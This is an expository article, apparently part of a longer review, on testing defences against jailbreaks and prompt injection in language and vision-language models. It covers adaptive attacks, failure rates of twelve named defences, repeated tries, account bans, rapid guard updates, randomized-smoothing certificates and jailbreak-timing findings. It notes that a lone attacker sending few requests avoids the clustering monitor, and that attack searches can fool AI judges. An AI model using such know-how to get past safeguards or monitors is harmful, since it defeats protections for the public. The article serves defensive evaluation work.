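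Developers have often seen the attacks in public benchmarks and may have trained their defences on them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Dynamic defences are supposed to avoid this problem by responding after the attacker has settled on a prompt, but an attacker may know the rule by which they choose a response. If $F(d, a)$ is again how safe the outcome is when response $d$ meets attack $a$, and $r(a)$ is the response that the rule picks, then

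$$\min_a F(r(a), a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_d F(d, a)$$

The right-hand side is the result for a defender who always finds the best response, and the left-hand side is the result for one who relies on the rule. If the rule classifies even one kind of attack as an ordinary request, the attacker can use that kind every time.

### What a fair test requires

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because designs leak and attackers can often work them out. A fair test of a defence makes the same assumption and specifies what access the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities or scores from those who see only the finished output.

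The attacker's budget is more contentious. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a rented cluster of processors can break in 24 hours isn't truly secure. That is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but many operators have a more modest aim. A filter against insulting captions that takes a day of computing to beat will stop nearly everyone who wants one. For such an operator, a more useful test would report how the attack success rate rises with time, money and the number of attempts.

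Tests should include both human and automated attackers, because software can work through thousands of variations and people are better at coming up with new ideas. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human attackers succeeded in every scenario. The human result combines attempts from a competition with more than 500 participants, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant could break every defence.

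People also need to check the reported successes, because an automated attack that receives its scores from an AI judge may learn to fool the judge instead of getting past the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore verified their attacks by hand.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed attempts, scored the results, and used the scores to propose better ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work.

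| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Above 90% for Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% for MELON; above 80% for Data Sentinel, on a different measure |

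Most of these defences had looked excellent in earlier tests. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The study is less informative about the defences in dispute here. It covers language models and text attacks, not multimodal models. Most of the 12 defences are also meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target users who themselves want harmful answers, and both failed almost completely.

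Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary. The automated search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service can keep secret. The results are therefore only weak evidence about a filter like MLLM-Protector, which looks for harmful content in a finished answer. An attacker can reword a prompt freely, but an answer that is useful for making a weapon has to include the instructions in some form.

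Dynamic defences are more worrying because two of the 12 defences work in similar ways to them. RPO searches in advance for a protective instruction to add to the prompt, much as AdaShield does. MELON runs the model a second time on a changed input and compares the two runs, which is also the idea behind JailGuard. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew its design. Few dynamic defences for VLMs have faced adaptive attacks, so the low attack success rates reported for the rest are weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker.

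Nasr and colleagues are more positive about training that keeps searching for new attacks. In earlier research on image classifiers, this gave meaningful protection against the kinds of attack included in the search. SafeMLLM uses this approach but wasn't among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, although their own attacks still worked against several filters combined.

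### Adding layers and counting tries

Suppose 1,000 attempts reach a system. The model's alignment lets 100 of them through, and the filter on its own would miss 50 of the 1,000, or 5%. If the two failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of the 100, so five attempts succeed. If the failures overlap completely, all 50 attempts that the filter would miss also get past the model, so 50 succeed and the model's alignment adds nothing to the filter.

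More generally, if the model lets through a share $a$ of attempts and the filter would miss a share $f$, the share $P$ that gets past both lies between two limits:

$$\max(0,\ a + f - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(a, f)$$

The separate failure rates of the model's alignment and the output filter don't determine how well the two work together. An operator can test the combination by running the filter on harmful outputs that the model's alignment failed to prevent. If the filter misses a much larger share of these than of harmful outputs in general, the two defences' failures overlap.

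Some attempts that get past the model's alignment will probably also get past the output filter, because an adaptive attacker looks for attempts that beat both. The layers may also share a weakness. For example, if the model and the filter use the same image encoder, both may misread the same picture. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time against leading commercial VLMs that combined alignment, safety instructions and filters.

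Even a rate of 0.5% gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Number of tries | At 0.5% per try | At 5% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 92.3% |
| 200 | 63.3% | above 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating a request may produce the same refusal, which makes the table too pessimistic, but attackers also learn from their failures, which makes it too optimistic.

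The table also shows why limits on accounts are valuable. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, closing an account after 10 suspicious tries cuts the attacker's overall chance from 63.3% (over 200 tries) to 4.9%, with no improvement to the model or the filter. An attacker who can open 20 accounts gets 200 tries again, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

Monitoring can have a similar effect without a fixed limit. Suppose each try has a probability $b$ of getting the account closed before it produces anything harmful. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds from that account is

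$$\frac{p}{p + b}$$

With $p$ at 0.5% and $b$ at 10%, this is 4.8%. With ten such accounts it rises to about 39%.

Operators can't simply close an account at the first flag, because filters also flag harmless users. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag. Requiring three flags within 100 requests would reduce the risk to about 1 in 50,000 if false alarms were random, but they are more common on some topics than others. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers flagged difficult chemistry questions far more often than ordinary conversations, so a chemist could easily collect three flags in an afternoon. A person should therefore review flagged accounts before the service closes them.

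*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the value of bans. During the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time, because actually closing accounts would waste testers' time and make the results erratic. The size of the penalty is based on how long a second group of testers takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

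None of this applies to a downloaded model, which has no accounts to close.

### Updating a defence after an attack

If no defence stops every attack, a service can try to notice new attacks quickly and block similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, were the first to test this idea systematically. They assumed that the defender had seen only one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these variations, along with harmless requests, to update the defence.

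The best of the five methods tested was fine-tuning a guard model that checks requests. Averaged over three language models, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attempts with the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified strategies, which represent attackers who adapt to the update. The refusal rate on ordinary requests rose only slightly. Generating more variations of the attacks helped much more than using a more capable model to generate them.

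Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator can recognise a successful attack afterwards, for example through a slow but careful review. An attack that nobody notices can't trigger an update. They also modified each strategy only once, whereas a real attacker can respond to every update with another change.

A later system, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), updated one guard through ten attacks in a row. After each full update, the guard stopped every test attempt of the attack it had just learned. When training ended early, at a target of 95%, it stopped 86% and 92% of attempts for the two hardest attacks. These tests were run right after each update, so they don't show whether the guard still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

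Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a system in commercial use since April 2026 at Sangfor Technologies, where some of them work. It updates a text guard with 1.7 billion parameters. People at the company collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, because they consider automatic detection of these too unreliable. For new kinds of harmful content, the system also looks for unusual traffic. It converts each conversation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

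$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big)$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of those ten examples. If their average similarity to the conversation is 0.9, the score is 0.1, and if it is 0.6, the score is 0.4. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do, then groups similar ones together. A group goes to a person for review once it has at least 30 members. This keeps the reviewers from drowning in oddities, but a lone attacker who sends 20 careful requests would never form a group.

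Once a person confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are also about gambling, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the whole subject. The system then selects examples according to the kinds of mistake the current guard makes, and retrains the guard on them.

According to Ming and colleagues, adapting to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours and about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours of work for the manual process. In two months, the system updated the guard to meet the company's release standard for 14 of 15 new threats without further help. These are the company's own figures, and they do not measure whether attackers could then get around the updated guard.

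A delay of 16 hours matters more for some harms than for others. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers over weeks, and an update on the second day could stop most of those answers. A sexualised picture of a real person can cause damage within minutes that no later update can undo. Peng and colleagues and Ming and colleagues both worked with text, so it is still unclear how well a single example would help a filter recognise variations of an attack through images.

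### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests can't prove that a defence has no weaknesses. Certified robustness aims to provide such a proof for a limited set of changes to the input. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted randomized smoothing, a well-known method of this kind, to VLMs. Like RESTA, the method relies on random noise, but it uses the noise to calculate how much change the system can withstand.

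The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and runs the VLM on every copy with the same text. A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the majority label decides the outcome. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives harmless answers, and $p$ is more than half, then no change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can turn the majority to harmful. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at 50% and 1.5 at 93.3%. The proof works because a small change to the original image barely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies.

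Nobody can run every possible copy, so the software estimates a lower limit for $p$ from a sample. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and all 100 copies in a sample give harmless answers. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 93.3%, so $R$ is about 0.37. If the sample had 10,000 copies and all gave harmless answers, $R$ would be 0.80. Earlier work required 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image. Seferis and colleagues calculate that using a hundredth or even a thousandth as many reduces $R$ only slightly on average. Even 100 runs per request would be too expensive for most services.

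The radius is also small in practice. It measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph of 336 by 336 pixels, a radius of 0.80 allows a shift of 0.0014 in each value, about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Shifting every value by eight steps, which a person might hardly notice, produces a total change of about 18. A radius that large would require noise so strong that little of the picture remained.

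The guarantee also depends on the judge. If the judge mislabels a share $\epsilon$ of answers and $q$ is the share it labels harmless, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

Seferis and colleagues prove that when $\epsilon$ is unknown but below 50%, using $q$ in place of $p$ is still safe. The proof assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose instead that it passes 40% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If only 30% of answers are harmless, the judge will label 58% of all answers harmless, and the system will certify an image that usually leads to harmful answers.

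The certificate doesn't cover changes to the text, which stays fixed. It also doesn't cover attacks like FigStep that put readable writing in the picture, because these don't depend on tiny changes. If a harmful request already gets a harmful answer, there is no safe behaviour to certify. The method is best suited to supporting the narrower claim that an attacker can't overturn a particular refusal by slightly altering the image.

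### How long experts need

Any defence can probably be broken, so the time it takes to break one is a useful measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading AI systems released up to October 2025 and found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

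The effort required to break safeguards had risen sharply in some cases. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute attributes progress like this to extra layers of safeguards, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It expects novices to need far longer than its experts.

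But protection was very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives a figure of about 5 hours for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Operators worried about abusive images or fraud therefore can't assume that the 7-hour figure applies to their problem.

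More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

Estimates of attack effort in expert hours can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, the hours a human expert once needed are no longer a good estimate of the attacker's effort.

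### A usable meaning of "reliable"

Calling a defence reliable means little without saying against whom. A more useful claim has the form

$$\Pr[\text{an attacker of type } A \text{ succeeds within budget } B] \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the highest failure rate that the operator will accept. For example, an operator might claim that at most 5% of novices with one account, a description of the safeguards and two weeks to spend can get usable answers to most of a given list of harmful questions. The claim should also include a false-positive rate.

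A claim like this can be tested. If 59 people who fit the description try and all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%. To support a limit of 0.5%, 598 people would have to try and all fail. These numbers assume that the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as real attackers. Anthropic's tests of its 2026 classifiers come fairly close to this form because they measure vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and the hours attackers needed, but they don't measure the share of attackers who succeed.

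The acceptable failure rate depends on what the attacker could do with a success. Clymer and colleagues connect the two by estimating how many people would give up as misuse takes longer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people consider a harmful project. With an unprotected model, the project takes 4 weeks, and 200 of them are willing to spend that long. Safeguards raise the time to 12 weeks, which only 20 are willing to spend. If 1% of those who persist succeed, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 2 to 0.2. Without any AI model, the project would take 20 weeks and 5 people would persist, giving 0.05 expected successes. The protected model therefore adds 0.15, which the developer can compare with a limit set in advance.

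The weakest inputs are the estimates of how many people would persist and how many of those would succeed, which rest largely on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues present the method as an example for a hypothetical developer, not as a finding about any real system.

They also want the developer to keep testing after release, offer rewards for new jailbreaks, update the safeguards every 24 hours, and restrict access if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In their example, the developer must show that the risk would stay below the limit for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, because fixing the problem could take that long. A developer who has published a model's weights can't give the same assurance.
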